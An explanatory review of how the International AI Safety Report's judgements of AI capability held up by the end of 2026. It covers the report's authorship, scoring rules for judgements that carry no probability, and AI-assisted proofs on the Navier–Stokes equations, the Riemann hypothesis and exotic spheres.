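# How the International AI Safety Report's Judgements of AI Capabilities Held Up by the End of 2026

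## The reports and how their judgements were reached

The International AI Safety Report is a series of government-backed reviews of research on advanced artificial intelligence. Each full edition covers what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and which technical methods might limit that harm. The series is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The interim report and the January 2025 edition made many statements about what AI could not yet do, what there was no good evidence it could do, and how fast the resources behind it would grow. By December 2026 enough had happened to check these statements. To check them fairly, readers need to know who made them, what evidence they were based on and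 the cutoff date for that evidence.

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning general models at or beyond the level of the best then available, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) states that the report would summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, and would make no policy recommendations. Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, named the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as the inspiration.

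### Who writes, and who has the last word

The working rules date from 1 February 2024 and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decision on scope and content, including the wording.

The interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts. A writing group of sixteen drafted it under a lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, with Sören Mindermann of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, as scientific lead. Nearly all the other contributors were senior advisers (26) or people whom governments and international bodies had nominated (32). The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey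 Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who publicly disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance.

The nominees form the Expert Advisory Panel. Its members came from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and later also from the OECD. The panel meets at least twice while an edition is being prepared and comments on drafts, but it does not approve the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put this more bluntly than before, writing that the panel "provided technical feedback only". So "government-backed" means that governments asked for the work and nominated reviewers, and that Britain ran the secretariat. A disclaimer at the front of the interim report rules out the reading that thirty governments endorsed any particular claim about what AI can do.

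Under the UK government's rules, the Chair and the secretariat first try to resolve disputes by bringing the panel to agreement. If that fails, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final draft, and anyone who still disagrees may add a note of dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

The appendix to Bengio's interim report has two such notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe thought the general tone "excessively negative" and wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the flow of information, along with human-rights assessments. Neither note disputes a statement about capability. Disagreement over capabilities appears in the main text, in sentences of the form "some experts think", which don't name or count the experts.

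### Editions and closing dates

| Edition | Publication | Latest evidence | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | No stated closing date; references run into May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards |
| January 2025 edition | 29 January 2025 | Work published before 5 December 2024 | The same, at greater length |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | No stated closing date; results as recent as August 2025 | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
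| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | No stated closing date; models as recent as autumn 2025 | Safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | Work published before December 2025 | Risks at the frontier of AI capability |

The UK government released the interim report five days before Bengio presented it at the AI summit in Seoul. Its writers had about six months from the Bletchley commission and worked close to the deadline. The reference list includes a preprint on autonomous weapons from May 2024, the month the report was released. Their statements about the most advanced AI referred to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra.

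The evidence for the January 2025 edition closed on 5 December 2024. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives 29 January 2025 as the publication date. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note about them at the front, but the body of the report did not change. Its statements about "current" AI therefore describe what was publicly known in early December 2024, although governments discussed the report in Paris in February.

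Bengio introduced the Key Updates, short reports between full editions, because the field moves too fast for a yearly publication. *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers capabilities and bears most on the earlier statements. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers methods for making AI harder to misuse and companies' plans for managing risk. The release carried by AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), gives the second update's date.

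The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Its new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, worked with a team of more than thirty. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope by leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The gap between evidence and publication was about nine weeks, compared with eight the year before.

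### What counted as AI, and what counted as evidence

The International AI Safety Report was commissioned to cover "frontier AI", but it uses the term *general-purpose AI*, meaning AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The term covers chatbots, image generators, robot-control models such as Google's PaLM-E, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule. It excludes "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. A specialised product still qualifies if its makers built it from a general-purpose model, as when a company tunes a language model for mathematics. General-purpose AI needs to be far less capable than "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a possible future AI that would match or beat people at nearly all mental work.

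*Training* is the process in which a model makes predictions about large amounts of data and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. For example, the model is shown the first 500 words of an encyclopedia article and has to predict the 501st. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce an answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems.

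As for evidence, much AI research appears online without peer review, and the writers accepted such work on condition that it was "high-quality". Bengio's interim report has six criteria for that:

- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
- It deals with possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically.
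- It is open about the limits of those methods.
- It has had influence among scientists.

The January 2025 edition lists the same six as "indicators", which is the better word. The writers cannot have applied them as a checklist, because the interim report's reference list includes Midjourney's user documentation and Meta's launch page for Llama 3, neither of which discusses method critically. Presumably they wanted to record that the products existed and what their makers claimed about them, and these sources are adequate for that.

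The companies that build AI had no part in writing the reports, but some could influence the judgements by commenting on drafts. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, with the partial exception of Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, whom Japan had nominated to the panel. When the interim report was released, the UK government announced that the full edition would take evidence from industry. Fourteen companies reviewed the draft of the January 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI is not on that list of reviewers, but it is on the list for 2026. The writers considered the comments and decided which to use.

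The reports cite a great deal of company research. They mark with an asterisk every reference that an AI company published, and preprints for which at least half the authors worked at one. The asterisk matters most where no outsider had checked the result. For example, the interim report says that Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the source is Anthropic's own description of its model.

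None of the six criteria covers results that a company had obtained but kept to itself. The closest thing to a rule is the word "published" in the January edition's closing date, which excludes them by implication. A model running only inside a company in November 2024, however good, therefore could not count against a statement about what AI was unable to do. The January edition acknowledges this gap: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Its statements about what AI could not do are best read as covering only AI that outsiders could see.

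### The two lists headed "most experts agree"

Both editions have a summary box that lists things general-purpose AI can do and things it cannot. These lists are the most compact judgements of capability in the series. The table quotes the items.

| Subject | Bengio, interim report (May 2024) | Bengio, January 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| **Can do** | | |
| Programming | "Assisting programmers and writing short computer programs" | "Assisting programmers and performing small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks" |
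| Conversation | "Engaging in fluent conversation over several turns" | "Engaging in fluent conversation in many languages" |
| Mathematics and science | "Solving textbook mathematics and science problems" | "Solving textbook mathematics and science problems at up to a graduate level" |
| Images | No item | "Creating images that are hard to distinguish from real photographs" |
| Research help | No item | "Finding and summarising information relevant to a question or problem", from many sources |
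| Mixed media | No item | "Working simultaneously with multiple 'modalities' such as text, video, and speech" |
| **Cannot do** | | |
| Robotics | "Performing useful robotic tasks such as household tasks" | "Performing useful robotic tasks such as household work" |
| Truthfulness | "Reliably avoiding false statements" | "Consistently avoiding false statements" |
| New ideas | "Developing entirely novel complex ideas" | No item |
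| Long projects | No item | "Independently executing long projects, such as multi-day programming or research projects" |

In the eight months between the two reports, the list of abilities doubled from three items to six. Two of the original three also became more demanding, with short programs replaced by medium-sized software tasks and textbook problems extended to graduate level. The list of inabilities still had three items, and household robotics and false statements stayed on it with trivial changes of wording.

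The January list dropped the item about novel ideas without explanation. The item was not added to the list of abilities either, so its removal is only weak evidence that the experts had changed their minds. They may have found the phrase too vague to defend. The claim had been shaky from the start. The box in the interim report said that models could not form novel ideas, but the body said only that the extent to which they can form entirely new concepts "appears to be limited", and cited a single survey of open problems in AI safety.

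Long projects were probably added to the list of inabilities because, by late 2024, companies were investing heavily in agents, systems that plan and act on a computer with little human oversight. The January International AI Safety Report described rapid progress on tests of web browsing and coding, but also found that agents still struggled with work of many steps. Of all the items on either list, this one is the closest to being measurable, because it refers to a length of time.

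Neither box cites a survey or a vote to support its claim about what "most" experts think. The majority is the writers' estimate of opinion in their field, which the advisers and the panel had the chance to correct. The heading over the inabilities in both editions includes the word "currently". Neither list contains forecasts, so an item could be true on the day of publication and false within the year.

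Any claim that AI cannot do something is also uncertain because researchers never observe a capability directly. As Bengio's interim report explains, they see what a system does with particular prompts and tools, and infer the rest. Users have repeatedly found better ways to draw out what a model can do after its release; merely asking a model to "think step-by-step" improved its answers to some problems. The January report added that careful tuning and access to tools can significantly change how well a model performs. Researchers also sometimes overestimate a system, when it does well on a test but then fails under slightly different conditions. An entry on the list of inabilities therefore meant that nobody had yet got a publicly known system to do the thing dependably with the methods tried by then.

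## How to score a judgement that carries no probability

Almost no capability statement in the interim report or the January 2025 edition comes with a probability. Neither report uses calibrated terms like the IPCC's, which tie words such as "likely" to fixed ranges of probability. The statistical tools used to grade forecasts in forecasting tournaments need a probability, and most of the statements were not forecasts anyway. Before grading a statement, a scorer has to settle what it claimed and which date the claim was about.

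### Four kinds of statement

The capability sentences in the two editions fall into four kinds, each with its own test.

| Kind | Example | Right if | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability statement | AI is "currently not capable of" tasks such as "independently executing long projects" (Bengio, January 2025 edition, section 1.2) | No publicly known system did it dependably by the closing date | Someone had already shown a system doing it |
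| Absence-of-evidence statement | There is "not yet any substantial evidence" that AI "can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks" (Bengio, interim report, executive summary) | A thorough search at the time would have found no good evidence | Good evidence was public and the writers missed it |
| Conditional projection | "If recent trends continue", some models "will be trained using 40x to 100x more compute" by the end of 2026 than the largest of 2023 (Bengio, interim report, executive summary) | The trends continue and the figure lands in the range | The trends continue and the figure lands outside it |
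| Open-range statement | Capabilities "could advance slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" (Bengio, January 2025 edition, section 1.3) | Progress takes any of the listed speeds | Progress takes none of them |

One public demonstration before the closing date can refute a statement that AI systems cannot do something, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because someone else might have succeeded. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that results depend so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that researchers can hardly prove a system unable to do something. In an example from the interim report, GPT-4 first appeared to score 42.5% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, but researchers later got 84.3% from the same model. If a newer model or method succeeds, the statement no longer holds, but that does not show it was false when it was made.

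A statement that there is no evidence of a capability is about the research literature, so it can be true even if some system could already do the task and nobody had checked. Refuting it requires a good study that was public by the closing date and that the International AI Safety Report missed.

The conditional projection follows almost arithmetically from its condition. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, had been growing about fourfold a year. Three years at that rate give a 64-fold increase, well within the projected range of 40 to 100. If the trend breaks, the projection no longer applies, but that doesn't make it wrong. Bengio's accompanying judgement in the January edition, that continued exponential growth in training resources was "likely feasible" but "not guaranteed", does not depend on that condition and can therefore be wrong.

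An open-range statement is almost impossible to get wrong. Only a standstill or a decline would have contradicted the statement about the pace of progress. That statement is also the closest thing to a general forecast in either edition, so it is a useful example of what happens when a scorer tries to assign a number to such a statement.

### The scoring rules and a worked example

A scoring rule turns a forecaster's probabilities and the actual outcome into a single number. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, set out the standard rules for cases with several possible outcomes, using the convention that a lower score is better. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) traces one of the two best-known rules to Brier in 1950 and the other to Good in 1952.

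Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²

Here each p is the probability the forecaster gave to one outcome, and the matching o is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0, for certainty in the right outcome, to 2, for certainty in a wrong one.

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the outcome that happened)

This score starts at 0 and has no upper limit, so a forecaster who calls something impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. It depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. According to *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), when there are more than two possible outcomes, this score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules with that property.

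Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that extremely rapid progress has a 60% chance, and rapid and slow progress 20% each. Reporting those numbers gives an expected Brier score of 0.56. Reporting one third for each outcome worsens the expected score to 0.667, and claiming to be certain of extremely rapid progress worsens it to 0.8.

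Reading the open range as a one-third chance for each speed gives a Brier score of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667, whatever happens. The forecaster who puts 60% on the fastest outcome and 20% on each of the others scores (0.4)² + (0.2)² + (0.2)² = 0.24 if the fastest occurs, and (0.6)² + (0.8)² + (0.2)² = 1.04 if the slowest does. On average, the 60% forecast does better if the true chance of the fastest outcome is above about 47%.

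Neither rule accounts for the order of the three speeds. If a forecaster expected extremely rapid progress, the forecast was closer if progress turned out to be rapid than if it was slow, yet the Brier score is 1.04 in both cases. The *ranked probability score*, which Hilfiker and colleagues also describe, does account for the order. It adds up the probabilities from the slowest speed to the fastest, compares the running total at each speed with what happened (0 for speeds slower than the actual one, 1 from there on), and sums the squared differences.

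| Forecast (slow / rapid / extremely rapid) | Outcome | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Slow | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.556 |
| One third each | Rapid | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.222 |
| One third each | Extremely rapid | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.556 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | Slow | 1.04 | 1.609 | 1.00 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | Rapid | 1.04 | 1.609 | 0.40 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | Extremely rapid | 0.24 | 0.511 | 0.20 |

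On the ranked score, even the one-third reading is a bet of sorts, because it does best if the middle outcome comes.

### What the open range was worth

The reports give no weights to the three speeds, so a scorer who reads them as one-third each is adding those weights. In the interim report, Bengio recorded that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely" while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". Averaging such firm and opposed views could produce almost any distribution, depending on how many experts held each view, which the writers did not count.

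The choice of three categories is also arbitrary. The 2026 edition uses four OECD scenarios, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Equal weights on four outcomes give a Brier score of 0.75. A forecaster who knows just as much as before scores worse only because the list is longer. The earlier editions also don't define the rate of improvement that separates "rapid" from "extremely rapid".

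The interim report described the three speeds of progress as views that experts "variously support". In the January edition, Bengio wrote that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". The later wording can be false because it makes a claim about the evidence. A critic could argue that by December 2024 the evidence for slow progress was thin, and that the January edition gave that view equal standing out of courtesy to the people who held it.

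Policymakers could still learn from the range that no plan should depend on a single speed, and for some decisions that is enough. An early-warning system that triggers safeguards when evidence of a risk appears, for example, is worth having at any of the three speeds. But the range does not help with an expensive measure that pays off at only one speed. If a government could spend 1 billion to avert a loss of 4 billion that would occur only under extremely rapid progress, it needs to know whether the chance of such progress is above 25%.

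In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found "little expert consensus" on which trajectory was most likely, but they partly addressed the problem by publishing some probabilities, which can be scored. For example, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon compress six years of progress (as measured by 2018 to 2024) into two.

### Four questions for every statement

For statements without probabilities, four plain questions do more than a formula:

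1. Was it true on the day of publication?
2. What was the time to overturning, meaning the months between publication and the first solid evidence that the statement no longer held?
3. In which direction was the error?
4. Did the text warn of change?

Whether a statement was true can depend on the date used to check it. For example, OpenAI's o3 results came out after the January edition's closing date but before its publication. It is fair to judge the writers by whether a statement was true at the closing date, but a minister reading it in February needed it to still be true then.

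Solid evidence that a statement has been overturned means a dated public result from a named system that meets the statement's own wording. A company's plans do not count. Some statements still stood on 5 December 2026, so their time to overturning is known only to be at least 30 months for the interim report and 22 months for the January edition. Leaving them out of an average would make the reports' statements look shorter-lived than they were.

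The direction of the report's errors can reveal bias only if the sample includes statements that could have overestimated AI, such as the projections and the lists of things AI could already do. An inability statement can be wrong only if AI proves more capable than the report stated, so in a sample of nothing but inability statements, every error will be an underestimate whether or not the report was biased.

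Both editions contain many warnings that their findings may change, most of them general. In the January edition, Bengio cautioned that evidence on capabilities "quickly becomes outdated" as new models come out. That caveat applies equally to every statement, so readers can't use it to tell which ones will become outdated first. A warning deserves more credit when it is attached to the particular statement being scored, as in the interim report's discussion of biological weapons. After noting that there was no strong evidence of a risk from current systems, Bengio added that future large-scale threats "have scarcely been assessed and are hard to rule out".

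### Where a fair-looking score goes wrong

Anyone who picks statements to score in December 2026 already knows which ones no longer hold, and may favour them because they make better stories. The best protection against this hindsight bias is to grade every item on a list already in the report, including the dull ones that still hold. The three inabilities in each summary box are one such list.

Easy statements cause the opposite distortion. The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own past predictions and remarks that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". Grading difficulty separately can correct for this. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* reviews a speculative account of AI's near future by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It scores predictions from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means the prediction "was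 already generally known" and 5 means it had no trend behind it. A prediction that matches expert consensus gets a 2 for difficulty. The summary boxes in the International AI Safety Reports list what "most experts agree" on, so hardly anything in them could rate higher than that, and even a perfect record for correctness would be a modest achievement.

When criteria are vague, the score depends heavily on the grader. The grader in the same review spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after a colleague commented. The score also depends on how much credit a partly correct prediction earns. Of ten predictions made in 2025, the State of AI Report counts two hits, five partials and three misses. That is a success rate of 20% if partials earn nothing and 45% if they earn half a point.

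A forecast that gives a number can still be hard to score. *How did Leo do* scores the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, including one that AI revenue would reach a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The scorer called this the clearest miss, with the best figure at $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, before April, was not so bad, and the scorer agreed that the mark was harsh. For quantities that multiply every year, the ratio between forecast and outcome is the better measure of error, but someone still has to decide how large a ratio counts as a miss.

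Even the person who wrote a prediction may not know when it has failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author had decided in the summer that the forecast had clearly failed, but on checking found the matter "more ambiguous than I assumed".

The AI safety reports have the same weakness. The interim report said there was "no strong evidence" that current systems posed a biological weapons risk. Eight months later, in the January edition, Bengio described experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than experts with internet access did. One company had raised its risk rating from low to medium. Real attempts would still take substantial further resources and expertise, according to the edition. If a better plan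 on paper is strong evidence of risk, the time to overturning was eight months; otherwise, these experiments did not overturn the judgement.

**Benchmark success and real use.** In the interim report, Bengio distinguished two ways in which a high test score can mislead, though its date and number make it tempting evidence. The test may be unreliable, with too few questions or wrong answers in the key, or it may be sound but a poor stand-in for the real task. Comparisons with people can also be weak. The human baseline on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, came from one graduate student. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and practical performance the "evaluation gap". They point out that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not mean that a model can build working software.

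A judgement that carries no probability can be scored by checking it against the kind of evidence its wording calls for. The report's lists of what AI cannot do use words like "useful", "consistently" and "independently", which describe real use, so a benchmark record alone does not overturn those judgements. If a judgement is about tests, a test result settles it. A scorer should decide which evidence will count before looking at the results, because it is always possible to ask for more proof of real-world usefulness.

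**Treating a description as a forecast.** A judgement about what AI can "currently" do describes the present, so later changes don't make it wrong if it was accurate when written. But a government that read the January edition in 2025 had to plan for later years, and an accurate description can go out of date too quickly to help with that. The time to overturning measures only how long the judgement stayed usable, so a short time doesn't show that the writers were careless.

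### Scores published so far

No outsider appears to have published an item-by-item score of either edition. The closest thing is a short passage in section 1.3 of the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues judged that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in the earlier report. The passage covers investment, agents and new reasoning methods, but does not assess individual statements. It is also a lenient test, because the January 2025 edition had listed slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possibilities, and one of the three was almost certain to fit.

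The passage does, however, amount to a judgement of which speed occurred. Bengio had used the same middle term in October 2025, when he described capabilities as evolving "rapidly and consistently" in a statement published in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. If "rapid" was the outcome for 2025, the one-third reading keeps its Brier score of 0.667 and the forecaster who put 60% on "extremely rapid" gets 1.04. A scorer who judged 2025 "extremely rapid" would give that forecaster 0.24. Neither of the first two editions contains a definition that would settle which outcome is correct.

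## Mathematics: from textbook problems to open conjectures

The interim report of May 2024 said that AI could solve "textbook mathematics" problems but could not develop "entirely novel complex ideas". Thirty months later, mathematicians working with AI had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The four scoring questions suit mathematics well because a valid proof leaves little room for argument about whether a system did the task, though it is harder to say how much of the thinking came from people.

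### Test scores and the words for them

The interim report's closest measure of "textbook mathematics" was GPT-4's score of 84.3% on the MATH benchmark, where AI systems had scored about 5% when it came out in 2021. By the January 2025 edition, OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%, matching a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. "Textbook" was a cautious description of these results because, as Bengio noted in January, the benchmark's questions range from primary-school exercises to problems that challenge olympiad winners.

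One reason for caution was that developers had sometimes accidentally trained models on a benchmark's answers. In one set of tests that Bengio described, adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems cut the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%. Error rates also rose with the number of reasoning steps, and faster than they would if every step carried the same risk of error. Some researchers concluded that the models were not reasoning at all.

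The January edition raised the textbook problems to graduate level and also reported that o1 scored 83% on "International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) qualifying exams", against 13% for GPT-4o. That description slightly overstates the exam, which was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a middle stage in choosing the United States team. Its fifteen questions have whole-number answers, so candidates write no proofs. In section 1.2, Bengio wrote more precisely that o1 did well enough to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

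Section 1.3.2 of the International AI Safety Report contains half a sentence on the olympiad, which records that AI had reached "medal-level performance" but does not name the company, the medal or the score. This was the strongest mathematical result in the edition, and it involved problems unlike those in textbooks, but the summary box did not mention it.

### From silver to gold

Olympiad contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to write full proofs for six problems. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal languages by hand. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days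 for others, far longer than contestants get.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits, without the translation or extra days needed a year earlier. Each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

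The Key Update of October 2025 called the improvement "particularly significant" but warned against reading too much into it. Mathematics tests favour problems with clear answers and established methods, whereas working mathematicians often have incomplete information and several possible approaches. One study found that reasoning models' scores fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Other studies found models reaching correct answers through faulty logic.

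The research group Epoch AI had built a harder test, FrontierMath, from new problems written by mathematicians. Nearly all the problems were kept private, and a program can check each answer. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and a month later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. The 2026 edition cites a study in which experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

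That edition also brought back novelty, which the January 2025 list had dropped. It listed "well-posed, exam-style maths and science problems at graduate level" among the things AI could do, and problems "that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" (reasoning that combines many separate steps) among the things it could not. This wording is narrower than "entirely novel complex ideas" and easier to test, since it concerns solving problems, and it was tested seven months after publication.

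### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a small region. The viscosity term spreads the motion out again. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time, or whether viscosity always prevents this. The Euler equations are the same equations without the viscosity term.

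On 3 September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described these problems as still open and mainly of intellectual interest, because an answer would not radically change how anyone models the weather (Tao, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that solutions to the equations can blow up, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official wording of the prize problem allows. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work if all of them ran throughout.

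At almost the same time, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released blowup proofs for the Euler equations and two related systems, also with a smooth force. They had used AI heavily, but the approach was older. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traced it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explained on the social network Mastodon, their method starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple. The larger motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, just before the blowup, and the method then adds a finer one on top. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rough outside force to make this work, but Alpöge and Buckmaster managed it with a smooth one.

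In November they removed the outside force altogether. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy for Navier–Stokes as one of those that experts had expected to work. It looks for a flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. The equations permit this, because any solution without an outside force has a copy at half the size, with twice the speed and a quarter of the duration. If the first stage takes one second, the whole infinite series of stages takes

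1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

and the speed doubles at every stage. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to find a flow that nearly behaves this way, then proved that an exact one exists close by. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the unforced Euler equations.

All these Navier–Stokes and Euler proofs have Lean versions, but Lean checks only the code, and the accompanying paper may argue differently. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September release. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

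### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the same day as the unforced fluid results, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a "real" and an "imaginary" part, and look for the points where it equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find and of little interest, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too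 high. The hypothesis implies that such errors grow only slightly faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, so he released 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

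- The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
- The logic is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

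The volunteers ran the last check on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not affect the result. Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Michael Rubinstein reported in November 2026 that computer checks had confirmed this result too, along with a shorter, 76,000-line version of the proof.

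Mathematicians were certain that the Riemann proof was correct well before they understood it. Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them and put Riemann last. The Euler proof was readable, and the Navier–Stokes proof was readable in principle but needed rewriting. The Riemann proof existed only as code, though a first look suggested that it used the full power of modern number theory.

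### Exotic spheres

OpenAI added a result in topology, the study of shape, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. Spheres exist in every dimension. An exotic sphere is a shape that can be stretched into an ordinary sphere of the same dimension without tearing, but not without creating creases or corners.

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that exotic spheres exist in seven dimensions. The smooth Poincaré conjecture held that none exist in four. GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture by constructing some, and that the main result had been verified in Lean. The smooth conjecture is separate from the original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

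### How much came from the AI

The announcement in September started an argument over who should get credit for the result. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) connects this argument with earlier ones about AI in chess and Go. Quanta Magazine credited AI in the headline of its article, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but credited "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary.

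Humans contributed a large share of the best-documented work on the fluid equations. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and said the AI pushed their programme to completion. Progress was slow for most of a year, then rapid in August 2026. Buckmaster found the first AI-written proof almost unreadable, and Lean confirmed it a week after the breakthrough.

OpenAI's contribution is harder to separate from other people's. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the outside-force approach after hearing of the unpublished work with Alpöge. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the approach reached OpenAI through people, its agents still had to carry out an extremely difficult programme, but they did not have to come up with the approach themselves.

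The Riemann proof took an expert months of repeated work. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026). So a human at least partly directed the work, and the AI did most of the last and probably hardest part. Nobody can yet say which new ideas were Alpöge's and which were Claude's, because nobody has extracted the ideas from the code.

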